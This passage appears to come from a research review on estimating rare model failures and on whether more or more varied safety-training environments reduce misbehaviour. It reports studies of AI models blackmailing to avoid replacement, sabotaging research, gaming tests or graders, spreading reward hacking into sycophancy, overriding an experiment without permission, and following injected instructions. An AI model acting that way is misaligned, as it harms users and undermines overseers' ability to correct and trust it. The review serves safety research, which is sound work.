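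They compared the estimates with only 10,000 direct samples per request, so their checks can't reach very low rates. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, went further by constructing more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish independently, some as low as one in a billion. They made the proposal by changing the model's parameters. With 128 samples per estimate from the small model GPT-2, 95% of estimates for events rarer than one in ten million fell within about 1.2 orders of magnitude (a factor of 16) of the true probability, averaged over events. That error is small enough to detect a thousandfold difference between doses but too large to detect a halving.

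A proposal that rarely produces one kind of failure causes a worse problem. Suppose it fakes the log entry half the time but deletes it only once in 100,000 responses. In 99.5% of experiments with 500 samples, no deletion appears and the estimate is near 80 per million instead of 100. In the other 0.5%, a deletion appears, and its weight of 2 pushes the estimate to about 4,000 per million. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible experiments is exactly right, but a developer runs the experiment once and will almost certainly get the low figure.

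Yang and colleagues call this under-coverage. They monitor the effective sample size, which falls when a few responses dominate the weights, but it is calculated only from responses that have appeared. In the example, every observed failure has the same weight, so the problem goes undetected.

If the proposal can never produce a deletion, even the long-run average estimate is too low. Angell and colleagues prevent this by blending some of the tested model's probabilities into the proposal at each token. This protection weakens quickly as responses get longer. If half of each token's probability comes from the tested model, a 20-token response may keep as little as about a millionth of its original probability. They also tried using the proposal for only the opening of the response and the tested model for the rest, which stops the weights from growing after the opening.

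The method requires access to the model's parameters. Angell and colleagues tested it on single replies, and they give a formula for conversations of several turns but no results. For an agent that takes many steps, the ratios multiply across all of them.

### Breaking a rare event into stages

Multilevel splitting replaces one very unlikely event with a series of likelier ones. It needs a score *s* that measures how close an attempt has come to failing, and a series of rising levels *L*₁, *L*₂ and so on up to *L*ₖ, where the failure occurs:

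P(failure) = P(*s* ≥ *L*₁) × P(*s* ≥ *L*₂, given *s* ≥ *L*₁) × … × P(*s* ≥ *L*ₖ, given *s* ≥ *L*ₖ₋₁)

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied this to Wu and Hilton's problem. Their score is the margin by which the target token leads or trails the strongest alternative. They start with 2,000 sets of the model's activations, taken from ordinary prompts just before it chooses a token, and set the first level at the score that the top 40% reach. They discard the rest and copy those they kept until there are 2,000 again. Then they move each copy in small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it below the level, so that the copies spread out. They repeat this, raising the level each time, until the target token leads, and multiply together the shares kept in each round.

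If 40% survive each of fifteen stages, the estimated probability is 0.4¹⁵, or about one in a million. Each stage estimates a common event from 2,000 attempts, so if the stages were independent, the random error in that estimate would be only about 11%.

The actual errors were far larger. When Parulekar and Liu repeated the estimation for the same token, the results typically varied by no more than about 25%. But the errors for different tokens had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 3.1 orders of magnitude, depending on the model and the type of prompt, so agreement between repeated runs did not indicate accuracy. They attribute much of the error to the random steps, which follow a simplified statistical description of the activations instead of the activations that real prompts produce. On the hardest type of prompt, a description with thin tails made the estimate at least a thousand times too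 low for 11 of 12 tokens, compared with 1 of 12 for their standard choice. These results all come from models with one to four layers and failures consisting of a single token.

Liu and colleagues avoid the simplified description by splitting partly written responses into copies. Suppose there are 1,000 such responses, each with a weight of 0.001, and ten seem likely to fail, judging by the model's activations. Those ten have a combined weight of 0.01. The procedure replaces them with 500 copies, each with a weight of 0.00002, and reduces the others to 500, keeping the total at 1,000. If five of the copies fail and none of the others do, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.00002, or one in 10,000.

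Every token comes from the model under test, and Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the responses are grouped, though a poor grouping makes it more variable. The lack of bias makes the method attractive for comparing doses, but a very variable estimate of a rare event is usually too low, as with importance sampling that misses a failure. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts other methods from statistical physics, but in tests by Yang and colleagues this approach found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

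### When the estimator's error changes with the dose

The estimated failure rate at dose *d* is roughly *c*(*d*) × the true rate, where *c*(*d*) is the share of failures that the estimator can find. The ratio between two doses is correct only if *c*(*d*) is the same for both. For example, if the estimator found 80% of failures at every dose, each rate would be 20% too low but the ratios would be right. Safety training changes which failures remain, so *c*(*d*) may differ between doses.

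Take the model that fakes log entries 80 times in a million and deletes them 20 times. Suppose training on 160 environments cuts faking to 1 in a million and leaves deletion unchanged. The table shows what two proposals would typically give. One is tuned to find faking, and the other is tuned on the trained model, where deletion is the main failure left.

| Failures per million | True rate | Proposal that finds faking | Proposal that finds deletion |
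|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| After 160 environments | 21 | 1 | 20 |

The true rate fell by a factor of about five, but it appears to fall eightyfold under the first proposal and not at all under the second. The first proposal misses the deletions, which made up 20% of the failures before training and 95% afterwards.

The other methods can make the same error. To save compute, Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. If safety training makes that sentence less likely but not its paraphrases, the forecast will overstate the model's improvement. In multilevel splitting, training may change the activations so that a statistical description that fitted one model fits the next one badly.

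Tuning a new proposal for each dose helps, but Yang and colleagues point out that Angell and colleagues' method needs examples of the failure to tune on. These are hardest to find at the highest dose, so the proposal will probably be worst there. Under-coverage usually makes the estimated failure rate too low, so the comparison will probably exaggerate the benefit of more training. Yang and colleagues' own method doesn't need such examples, but it needs a signal that guides the proposal towards the failure, and that signal could also become less useful as the model changes.

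The developer can check for this in several ways, and each catches something different.

**Behaviours with a known rate.** The developer checks the estimation method on a milder, related behaviour that is common enough to count at every dose, such as leaving a failed run out of a summary. If the method's estimate is accurate before training but ten times too low after 160 environments, a measured tenfold fall in the rare failure could be entirely estimation error. Parulekar and Liu similarly tuned their method on events with rates between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000, because direct sampling can measure those rates. The check is weaker if training affects the milder behaviour differently from the rare failure.

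In **cross-estimation**, the developer applies the proposal from each dose to the models from all the other doses, as in the table. If the estimates disagree, as they do in the last two columns, at least one proposal is missing some failures. The developer can then draw half the samples from each of the two proposals and weight each sample by dividing the model's probability for it by the average of the two proposals' probabilities. In the example this recovers both true rates, because each kind of failure is common under one of the proposals. Agreement between estimates is less informative, since all the proposals may miss the same failure.

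Failures should be most common at the lowest dose. In the example, a million direct samples there would contain about 100 failures, including about 20 deletions that the first proposal had missed. These samples don't validate the estimate at the highest dose, but a smaller direct sample at that dose can still expose a large error. If the failure rate after training were 1 per million, 300,000 responses would probably contain no failures, whereas at the true rate of 21 per million they would contain about six.

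### Comparing training methods by their rare failures

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) compares training methods by how likely the trained models are to give bad responses. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds fewer bad responses to correct as they become rarer. The paper's method, RePULSe, therefore trains a second model alongside the first to keep finding responses that score badly, and lowers the first model's probability of giving them.

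The first test of RePULSe used a case small enough for the probability of failure to be calculated exactly. A small model completed the phrase "This man is a" with at most two tokens, and a completion counted as a failure if it contained a word from a list of mostly swear words. Ordinary reinforcement learning cut the probability of failure quickly at first and then barely reduced it further. With RePULSe it kept falling to a much lower level. The average reward was nearly identical for both methods, so a developer who looked only at that would have missed the difference.

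For longer responses, they went back to counting bad responses. They trained models with 135 million and about 1 billion parameters, repeated each training run with 10 and 5 seeds respectively, and tested every run on 50,000 or 10,000 responses to held-out prompts. RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average performance and bad responses, at least where bad responses were already rare. Every method received the same number of samples, but RePULSe used half of its samples for the second model, so its main model got half as many updates. This made little difference where training had nearly converged, but in settings that needed longer training, RePULSe did much worse than ordinary methods with twice the updates.

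Zhao and colleagues drew their test responses from the trained model itself, although they already had a second model that specialised in finding failures. This was safer because training had made the responses that the second model could find less likely, so the remaining failures would tend to be ones it missed. Using it as the proposal would have introduced the bias described above. Direct sampling is also limited, since even 500,000 responses across ten runs provide little information about rates below one in 100,000. The test conditions were also close to those in training, because the held-out prompts came from the same sources as the training prompts and the reward model that guided the training was also used to identify bad test responses.

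## Does training on more environments reduce misbehaviour?

The easiest way to measure the amount of training is to count the environments, and researchers plotted this number against dangerous behaviour before today's language models existed. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) trained small game-playing agents on between one and 1,000 environments and counted how often the agents ended in catastrophe in environments they had never seen.

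### Lava on a small map

Each environment was a 5 × 5 map with one goal square and one lava square. Reaching the goal earned 1 point, stepping on the lava lost 1, and either ended the attempt. An agent that did neither within 50 moves scored zero. Kenton and colleagues considered this an acceptable failure and stepping on the lava a catastrophe. Every agent made a million training attempts, however many maps it trained on, and each method had nine training runs.

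After training on 1,000 maps, the standard agents were nearly perfect on those maps but still walked into lava on some new ones. Kenton and colleagues plotted the catastrophe rates on a scale from 0 to 9%, so on most new maps the agents did not walk into lava. But the agents had met lava in every training map, and their near-perfect record on those maps didn't mean they had learned to avoid it. Kenton and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents on similar maps generalised perfectly after training on 10,000 environments, so a large enough number may prevent these failures in a world this small.

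Two changes reduced catastrophes significantly, even with few training maps. One was to average the move ratings of nine separately trained agents, so that one agent's mistakenly high rating of a fatal move had less effect. The other was to add a blocker, a classifier trained on past catastrophes that vetoed moves it classified as dangerous. With more than 100 training maps, agents with a blocker solved fewer new maps than agents without one, possibly because the blocker vetoed too many safe moves.

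Averaging did not help significantly in CoinRun, the video game with the coin at the right-hand end of the level. Kenton and colleagues (OATML, 2019) trained five agents for each training-set size (10, 25, 50 and 200 levels), and did not try the blocker in this game. A jump can take about five steps to land, and the agent can't change course in mid-air. They suspect that agents who vote afresh at every step may begin one plan and continue with another.

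These agents are now of mostly historical interest, but the experiment measured harm and success separately, which is an advantage over many later ones. The two did not always change together. Agents that saw the whole map solved more new maps than agents that saw only the squares around them, but had similar catastrophe rates.

### More environments and more skill

The evidence from language models mostly concerns capability. *RLVE* trained four models, three with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 7 billion, on nested collections of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments. The smallest collection contained only multiplication, the set of 4 added division, sorting and a number game, and the two larger sets added graph problems, puzzles and calculus. All four models became more accurate on the 50 held-out environments as the collection grew.

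The training setup was the same for every collection, so a larger collection meant fewer problems from each environment. For example, over 400 updates of 128 problems, a model would learn from 51,200 multiplication problems, or from an average of 200 problems in each of 256 environments. The model trained on 256 environments did better, even though the multiplication environment could never run out of problems. The problems also didn't stay too easy, because the program made them harder whenever the model got 90% right. *RLVE* concludes that more data from one environment can't replace training on more environments.

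A separate run on all 400 environments raised a model's average score on six tests of mathematics, coding and logic by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing the model's original training raised it by only 0.49 points, with more than three times the compute. However, the model had already stopped improving on its original 136,000 problems, so part of the advantage may come from training on any new material. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated worlds for training agents, credits *RLVE* with a scaling law across 400 environments. That overstates the evidence, because *RLVE* compared only four numbers of environments, the largest of which was 256.

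Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, asked whether it is better to draw a fixed number of training problems from one environment or several. They trained one model on 20,000 problems that required writing a program from a description and examples. They trained another on 5,000 of these problems and 5,000 from each of three other environments, where the model had to predict a program's output, work out its input, or find an input that made a test fail.

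Spreading the problems over four environments significantly improved results on mathematics, which neither model had trained on. On coding tests, the model trained on four environments solved slightly fewer problems at the first attempt but more within ten attempts. This is a reasonable trade for capability, because someone can often check ten answers and keep the best. The slightly worse first attempt would matter more if the scores had measured good conduct, because an agent can do damage on its first attempt, for example by deleting a file.

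Sancaktar and colleagues also compared the 20,000 problems from four environments with 25,000 real problems from coding contests, and saw the same pattern. This comparison is harder to interpret because the source of the problems changed along with the number of environments. But increasing the number of real problems from 25,000 to 81,000 brought little benefit, which supports *RLVE*'s argument about data from a single environment.

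Computer-using agents show a similar trend. *GUI-GENESIS* (2026) trained agents on 240, 480 and 969 synthetic app environments, and success rose with each increase. The 149 test environments were also synthetic, so they were fairly similar to the training ones. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* reports steady gains for EnvScaler, a system with 191 environments. The trend has exceptions, though. For example, Zhu and colleagues found that success in visual puzzles and games fell beyond 60 environments.

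### Would conduct follow the same curve?

Training on more environments probably improves skill because narrow tricks don't score well in all of them. A trick for sorting lists is useless in a Sudoku, so a model trained on both scores better if it learns something more general. Honesty could generalise in the same way if it were the only rule that scored well in all the safety environments. But other rules may score just as well, such as "behave when this looks like a test" or "leave no evidence that the grader will read".

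Suppose each new environment has a probability *q* of giving honesty a different score from one of these rival rules. If the environments are independent, the chance that all *N* environments give the two the same score is (1 − *q*)^*N*.

| Environments | Chance that none separates the rules, if *q* = 5% | If *q* = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 100% |
| 40 | 13% | 100% |
| 160 | 0.03% | 100% |

Going from 10 environments to 160 makes a great difference if *q* is 5%, but none if *q* is zero. The rule "behave when this looks like a test" may well have a *q* of zero, because every safety environment is a test and may look like one. A rule that exploits a blind spot shared by all the graders may well have a *q* of zero too. Even the middle column is optimistic, since one environment out of 160 may have too little influence on training to correct the model.

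The agent that ran right instead of seeking the coin is an example of a rival rule surviving varied training, and more levels with the coin at the right-hand end would not have helped. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues distinguish between agents that lose their skill in a new situation and agents that keep their skill but pursue the wrong goal. Their agents trained on varied game levels designed to produce robust behaviour, and still failed on slightly modified ones.

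Walking into lava on a new map looks more like a loss of skill than like deception. It never earns reward, so a more skilful agent should avoid it. Lying and reward hacking, however, can earn reward, and a more skilful model may do them better. The curve from Kenton and colleagues is therefore weak evidence about deception, even though it measures harm directly.

A capability curve also depends on accurate scoring. Many of the environments in *RLVE* use problems whose answers are much easier to check than to find. A program can quickly verify a completed Sudoku, but to score a lie, the grader has to establish what the model knew and what it led the user to believe. Adding environments may average out some grading mistakes if they differ between environments, but if all the graders make the same mistake, more environments will teach the model to exploit it. Badly built environments can do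 further damage.

The model also needs to keep learning from each environment as it improves. *RLVE* could make its problems harder as the models improved. Safety environments have no equally obvious difficulty setting, although the developer could increase the temptation to misbehave or make cheating harder to detect. Without some such adjustment, adding environments could reduce misbehaviour simply because the model had stopped learning from the old ones. Recording how many tasks still produce a mix of good and bad attempts would help to rule this out.

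Some evidence suggests that misbehaviour learned in one environment carries over to others. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), training a model to game coding tasks raised its rate of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing in the training rewarded sycophancy. Training on sycophancy raised gaming in coding from 4.2% to 28.3%. The paper's countermeasure to reward hacking also carried over between domains, to varying degrees. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), reward hacking learned in a number puzzle persisted on harder programming problems, though at lower rates than on easier ones.

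If bad behaviour spreads like this, good behaviour might too. But *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) found that behaviour can depend heavily on the setting. In its experiments with models that learned from their own attempts, greater size and capability reduced harmful behaviour in one environment and increased it in another. The paper attributed the difference to features such as the role the model was given and hints that the scoring could be gamed. Most standard safety tests did not predict which models would behave harmfully.

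### What the safety studies have varied

No published study appears to have varied only the number of safety environments for a language model and reported misbehaviour on held-out tests. Anthropic's runs with mixed environments come closest, but they also changed the variety of environments. Other studies of safety training for agents use dozens of environments but don't vary the amount of training.

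In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) trained models with reinforcement learning in 82 environments containing 805 software tools. They scored each attempt on the choice of tools, their inputs, the final reply and helpfulness. For Qwen3-8B, a risk score averaged over four safety test suites fell from 52.7% to 15.9%, while a measure of ordinary tool use fell from 83.7% to 79.5%. The drop in risk is large, but it doesn't show whether training in 20 environments would have worked as well.

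The scoring method also mattered. When Loye and colleagues replaced their detailed scoring with simple rules about refusing and using tools, the risk score fell only to 24.2%. The same environments may therefore produce quite a different curve under another scoring method.

*ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to ignore instructions that attackers had hidden in material such as emails and database records. It used 60 environments for training and tested the agents on 28 others and on AgentDojo, a separately built test suite. Models first learned from successful examples without attacks, then went through reinforcement learning in environments with attacks. A comparison model had reinforcement learning without the attacks.

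| Model | Training | Tasks completed under attack, 28 new environments | Successful attacks, 28 new environments | Successful attacks, AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 67.6% | 36.1% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Without attacks | 73.9% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | With attacks | 75.9% | 18.1% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 38.2% | 25.1% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Without attacks | 68.9% | 32.4% | 13.1% |
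| Qwen3-4B | With attacks | 70.7% | 22.8% | 7.2% |

For the larger model, training without attacks produced nearly all of the improvement in the 28 new environments. A developer who compared only the first and third rows would have credited the safety environments with an 18-point fall, although they contributed about one point of it. They contributed almost nine points on AgentDojo.

The smaller model's results show why conduct has to be measured separately from capability. Training without attacks raised the model's task completion by 31 points, but attacks in the new environments also succeeded more often. Mou and colleagues suggest that the untrained model resists some attacks only because it is poor at following instructions. If so, adding capability environments could make a weak model easier to hijack while raising its test scores.

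Cost need not prevent anyone from measuring how misbehaviour changes with the number of training environments. Mou and colleagues generated environments automatically for about $0.59 each, although only 60 of 140 training candidates had a place where an attacker could plant an instruction that the agent would read. Each usable environment therefore cost roughly $1.40, before adding tasks and attacks. *EnvSched* (2026) lists collections of 85, 191 and 1,000 environments for training tool-using agents, so a large supply already exists for capability training.

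A first experiment could use nested sets of 4, 15 and 60 of these environments, with a control trained without attacks at each size. Trying six styles of attack on each of the 87 tasks in the 28 test environments would give about 520 trials per model. If the trials were independent, that would be enough to detect a fall in successful attacks from 25% to about 18%. Because the six versions of each task are related, the experiment would probably detect only larger differences. Each size would also need several training runs. The experiment would measure only resistance to hidden instructions, and a curve for deception or reward hacking would need its own environments and tests.

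## Does variety matter more than quantity?

A developer adding 100 environments could build 100 variations on a scenario that already works, or 100 scenarios with little in common. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how this choice affects misbehaviour. It compares more than a dozen training sets, but only one of its experiments varied the environments in reinforcement learning. The rest varied the transcripts or documents used in supervised training.

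The work began after Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time in tests using fictional scenarios where an AI agent faced replacement. More of the existing alignment training, which was mostly ordinary chat without tools, seemed unlikely to help much. When Anthropic ran a scaled-down version of its training on a smaller model, concentrating on the alignment data, misalignment fell only slightly and levelled off early.

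### Near-copies of the test

For most of the comparisons, Kutasov and colleagues measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three honeypots, which tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Without further training, it misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

They first trained the model directly on the problem. Claude generated tens of thousands of scenarios similar to the honeypots, and they fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) in which it had resisted the temptation. This lowered the rate only to 15%, even though the training closely resembled the test.

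Next they changed the responses by generating them with an extra instruction in the system prompt (the standing text that sets up a conversation). They removed the instruction before training. They got the best results by instructing the model to think carefully about its role, admit uncertainty and oppose deception. The model still resisted the temptation, but it now discussed the ethics of the situation instead of ignoring the opportunity. Training on these transcripts cut the rate to about 3%. They repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts in every set and got similar results, so the number of transcripts doesn't explain the difference.

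Tripling the improved set to about 85 million tokens lowered the rate from 3% to about 1%. This was the only step that changed the quantity of data but not its kind, and quantity seems to have helped. The difference is small in absolute terms, though, and reliably detecting it would take about 760 independent trials per model.

The most efficient set contained conversations where the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to affect more of the network without human approval. Claude explains the trade-offs, declines to pick a threshold, and suggests ways to speed up the human decision. Training on three million tokens of these conversations worked as well on the honeypots as training on 85 million tokens of near-copies of them.

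| Supervised training set | Misalignment on the three honeypots |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test, 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Near-copies with reasoning about values, 29 million tokens | about 3% |
| Near-copies with reasoning about values, 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice conversations, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice conversations, prompts not rewritten | 2% |
| Advice conversations, final responses not rewritten | 19% |

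The last two rows show results when steps in producing the advice set were left out. Normally, Claude rewrote each prompt to make it more realistic. At the end, it compared each response with the relevant part of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave, and rewrote the response to fit. Skipping the prompt rewrite made no clear difference, but skipping the response rewrite removed most of the benefit. Anthropic says that the same prompts had similar effects in reinforcement learning, but all the rates in the table come from supervised training.

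The model trained on the advice set also had the best overall score on an automated audit covering many kinds of misbehaviour, ahead of the models trained on 30 and 85 million tokens of near-copies. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included near-copies, hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them.

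This is good evidence that training data can work without resembling the test. It is weaker evidence that variety matters, because the advice set is also a single kind of conversation. To test variety, the experimenters would have needed to compare 3 million tokens of advice with, say, 3 million tokens split between advice and several other kinds of scenario.

Later Claude models trained with these methods never blackmail anyone in the original test, but recent Claude models have misbehaved in a newer one. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed models in a fictional AI laboratory as research agents that had objected to an experiment on welfare grounds. Five recent Claude models each blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 2 to 13 of 20 runs, although they always told the team. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would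 provoke such behaviour, partly by testing them on Opus 4.5, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use.

### Documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents before any chat training. Some of the documents discussed Claude's constitution in the style of blog posts, academic papers or podcast transcripts, and others were stories about AI systems behaving well. This is supervised training too, since the model learns to predict the text. Training on a large set that emphasised stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

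In a related series, over 300 million tokens of documents reduced blackmail from more than 60% to 25%, and the rate was still falling at 350 million. Quantity may not explain the whole drop, because variety may have grown along with it. The smaller sets were not random samples of the larger ones, and the method for generating documents aimed at variety. Claude listed about a hundred types of document, divided them into several thousand subtypes, and wrote documents for each.

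Adding about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the comparison. The stories added both a new kind of text and more text. Comparing them with another 30 million tokens of the existing kinds would separate the effect of variety from the effect of quantity.

To test whether the benefit would last, the team gave four versions of a smaller model the same amount of reinforcement learning in the same harmlessness environments. The versions differed in their supervised training, and three of them had trained on constitutional documents. Those that were better aligned at the start stayed ahead throughout.

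### The reinforcement learning experiment

One experiment, by Kutasov and colleagues, did vary the environments. It started from the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4, after some supervised training. The ordinary environments covered many topics, but most had the same form, with a harmful request or jailbreak attempt from the user and little or no system prompt.

The researchers made versions of some environments that kept the user's message but added definitions of tools the model could call and longer, more varied system prompts. Some of these prompts described a situation in which helping with the harmful request might be acceptable. The tools were never useful for the task, and a human user was always present. The researchers then trained models on several mixes of ordinary and altered environments and tracked the average honeypot score during training.

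The model's honeypot score improved faster when the training mix included altered environments. Anthropic calls this "a small but significant improvement in the rate" of progress. In the introduction to the same article, Anthropic makes the stronger claim that training in these environments substantially reduced misalignment. The more cautious wording is closer to what the experiment measured.

A model that improves faster doesn't necessarily end up better. Suppose misbehaviour falls to 10% after 1,000 steps with one training mix and after 800 with another, but both models end up at 8%. The second mix reaches 10% with a fifth less computing but doesn't make the final model behave any better. The experiment also doesn't show how the effect changes as variety increases, for example from two formats to four or eight. The mixes differed in how varied they were, but the reported result compares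 training with and without the altered environments.

Besides variety, the altered environments' closer match to the test format could also explain the faster improvement. Like the honeypots, they involve tools and detailed system prompts, even if they called for different behaviour. Adding formats that the honeypots don't use, such as group chats, would show whether variety helps without this resemblance.

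The altered environments may also have been harder. When a harmful request comes with a plausible excuse, the model probably behaves well on some attempts and badly on others, which gives it more to learn from. Adding equally long system prompts without an excuse would help test this.

### Turning variety into a dose

To plot misbehaviour against variety, experimenters need a way of measuring variety that would give other people the same number for the same environments. The simplest is to count families, as in the factorial design described earlier, but a count ignores how evenly the environments are spread. If *p*ᵢ is the share of environments in family *i*, the effective number of families is

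exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ)

If 160 environments are divided equally among four families, the effective number of families (the exponential of the Shannon entropy of their shares) is 4. If one family has 112 environments and the others have 16 each, it is about 2.6.

The Vendi score extends this formula to collections without predefined families. It replaces the shares with the eigenvalues of a table of pairwise similarities between samples, after dividing the table by the number of samples. The score is 1 if all 160 samples are identical and 160 if no two have anything in common.

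The result depends on how similarity is defined. In *Prismatic Synthesis*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2025) used several definitions to score the variety of training sets in over 300 supervised training runs on mathematics and language inference. They compared sets of equal size, drawn from a common pool to keep quality about the same. For mathematics, a score based on embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results on unseen tests. G-Vendi, a score based on how each example would change the parameters of a small model, had a correlation of 0.90.

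They also built two sets with different kinds of variety. One used 10,000 seed problems and 100 personas (descriptions of imaginary people that shape a problem's topic and wording), and the other used 100 seed problems and 10,000 personas. With 10,000 training examples from each, the first set led to much better results on unseen tests (54.8 against 38.2), but the second set had the higher embedding score for variety.

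Safety environments could easily have the same problem. A developer might tempt the model to hide a failed test in three settings: a hospital, a bank and a shipping company. The prompts would look very different, but the model might learn only to report failed tests. It might learn more from three different temptations in one hospital, such as hiding a failed test, borrowing a colleague's password and deleting a log, even though those prompts would look more alike.

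G-Vendi needs some adaptation for reinforcement learning. Jung and colleagues calculated it from finished answers, whereas in reinforcement learning the updates depend on the model's own attempts and change as it learns. One solution would be to calculate the score for every set of environments from the same starting model. The strong correlation also comes from capability tests and may not hold for misbehaviour.

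The abilities that Zhu and colleagues used to choose environments offer another measure of variety. They found 72 core abilities, such as identifying a target's position, across their 200 environments, and gave a candidate environment a lower score if it resembled those already chosen. A safety version of this measure could list ways of misbehaving and the judgements needed to avoid them.

Training environments can also vary in format. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes changing an agent's goals or starting conditions from changing the rules of its world, such as which actions it can take, what they do and what feedback it receives. By this standard, the tools in Anthropic's experiment were a small change, because the model never needed them. Requiring the model to use a tool that it could misuse would be a larger change.

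Some formats also make it harder to train on many environments together. Zhu and colleagues compared a single model trained on a mixed set with separate models for each environment. On average, the single model did 1.3% worse when the environments used text and 10.7% worse when the same environments used images. Results could therefore worsen as variety increases because certain formats interfere with one another, even if variety is otherwise helpful.

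The scoring can vary as well. In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 3.6-27B write ethical dilemmas, generate a marking scheme for each and score its own answers. For reinforcement learning, they multiplied the reward from the marking scheme by a reward for following a general statement of principles. On AgentHarm, a test of how far an agent carries out harmful requests, the model scored 22.6 before this training (lower is better). Training with the principles alone raised the score to 26.7, training with the marking schemes alone lowered it to 16.1, and training with both lowered it to 14.9.

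On a test of blackmail, leaking and lethal harm, the marking schemes alone did little, while the combination reduced misbehaviour from 79.1% to 9.0%. All of these models trained on the same prompts, so a second kind of reward can apparently help without any new scenarios. However, the improvement may have come from a stricter standard rather than from variety, because multiplying the rewards means an answer gets full marks only if it satisfies both.

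A developer would do best to vary one of these dimensions at a time, as the robotics study *RynnValue* (2026) did. It trained a model to estimate how far a robot was from completing its task, and shrank the training data in two ways. One series removed whole tasks and kept all the recorded episodes of the rest, while the other kept every task but removed episodes. Both series started from the full dataset and had comparable amounts of data at each step. On unseen tasks, adding tasks kept reducing the error over the whole range, but adding episodes stopped helping early.

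For safety training, a developer could start with 160 environments, ten in each of 16 families. The developer would then train one model on eight complete families and another on five environments from each of the 16. Both models would get 80 environments and the same number of episodes. If the second model misbehaved less on the far tests, and still did when the comparison was repeated with other random selections, that would be direct evidence that variety helps.

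### Ten tasks or three

In *Forge*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to improve the capabilities of Qwen2.5-7B. They trained it on up to ten kinds of optimisation problem, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities, then tested it on logic, mathematics, science and following instructions. They concluded that task variety drives generalisation more than data quantity does.

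| Kinds of training task | Average score on five unseen tests |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50.4 |
| 3 | 53.0 |
| 5 | 52.9 |
| 7 | 53.1 |
| 10 | 53.6 |

The model trained on ten tasks beat the one trained on three by 0.6 points, with about 30% as much data per task. This gap is too small to support the conclusion that variety matters more than quantity. Two of the five tests have only 500 and 198 questions. If the models' errors were independent, chance in which questions these two tests contain would alone give the difference between the models' average scores a standard error of about 1.1 points. Giving both models the same questions reduces this error, but the other three tests and chance differences between training runs add to it.

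The results on individual tests are also mixed. Using ten tasks instead of three gave better results on three of the five tests, equal results on science, and slightly worse results on one of the two mathematics tests. The average barely changed between three and seven tasks.

Other choices mattered at least as much as the number of tasks. In a separate experiment with only the route-finding problem, the average ranged from 51.5 to 52.9, depending on the proportions of easy, medium and hard problems and whether training presented them in order of difficulty. The best of these models scored 2.5 points higher than the untrained model, compared with 3.2 points higher for the model trained on ten tasks. With all ten tasks, presenting the problems in order of difficulty raised the average from 52.6 to 53.6, which is more than the difference between training on three tasks and ten.

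The comparison kept the total amount of data the same, so even a large gap wouldn't have shown that variety matters more than quantity. To show that, Li and colleagues would also have had to train on three tasks with several times as much data. Their results do suggest that dividing a fixed amount of data among ten tasks instead of three did no harm, which is useful to know because Zhu and colleagues saw performance fall when they spread training over too many environments.

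Safe behaviour may carry over to new tasks less readily than skill does. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) argues from theory and experiments that the relationship between a task and a safe way of doing it can be more complex than the relationship between the task and any way of doing it, safe or not. If so, a model might need examples from more tasks to learn safe behaviour than to learn the skill.

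*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) varied the diversity of safety data more directly, but for guard models, which are separate models that flag misbehaviour. The researchers added further kinds of misalignment to a guard model's training and tested it on kinds it had not seen. More varied training reliably helped guard models detect scheming, but on other tests it made little difference or reduced the share of misbehaviour they caught. Recognising misbehaviour is a different task from behaving well, so more varied training might affect a safety-trained model differently.

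### Better responses or more variety?

Better responses account for most of the improvement in Anthropic's supervised experiments, at least on the honeypots. When the training data were near-copies of the test, responses that reasoned about values lowered misalignment from 15% to 3% with about the same number of tokens. The advice conversations also depended on good responses. Without the final rewriting, training on them left misalignment at 19%, worse than the plainest near-copies, although those contained far more text.

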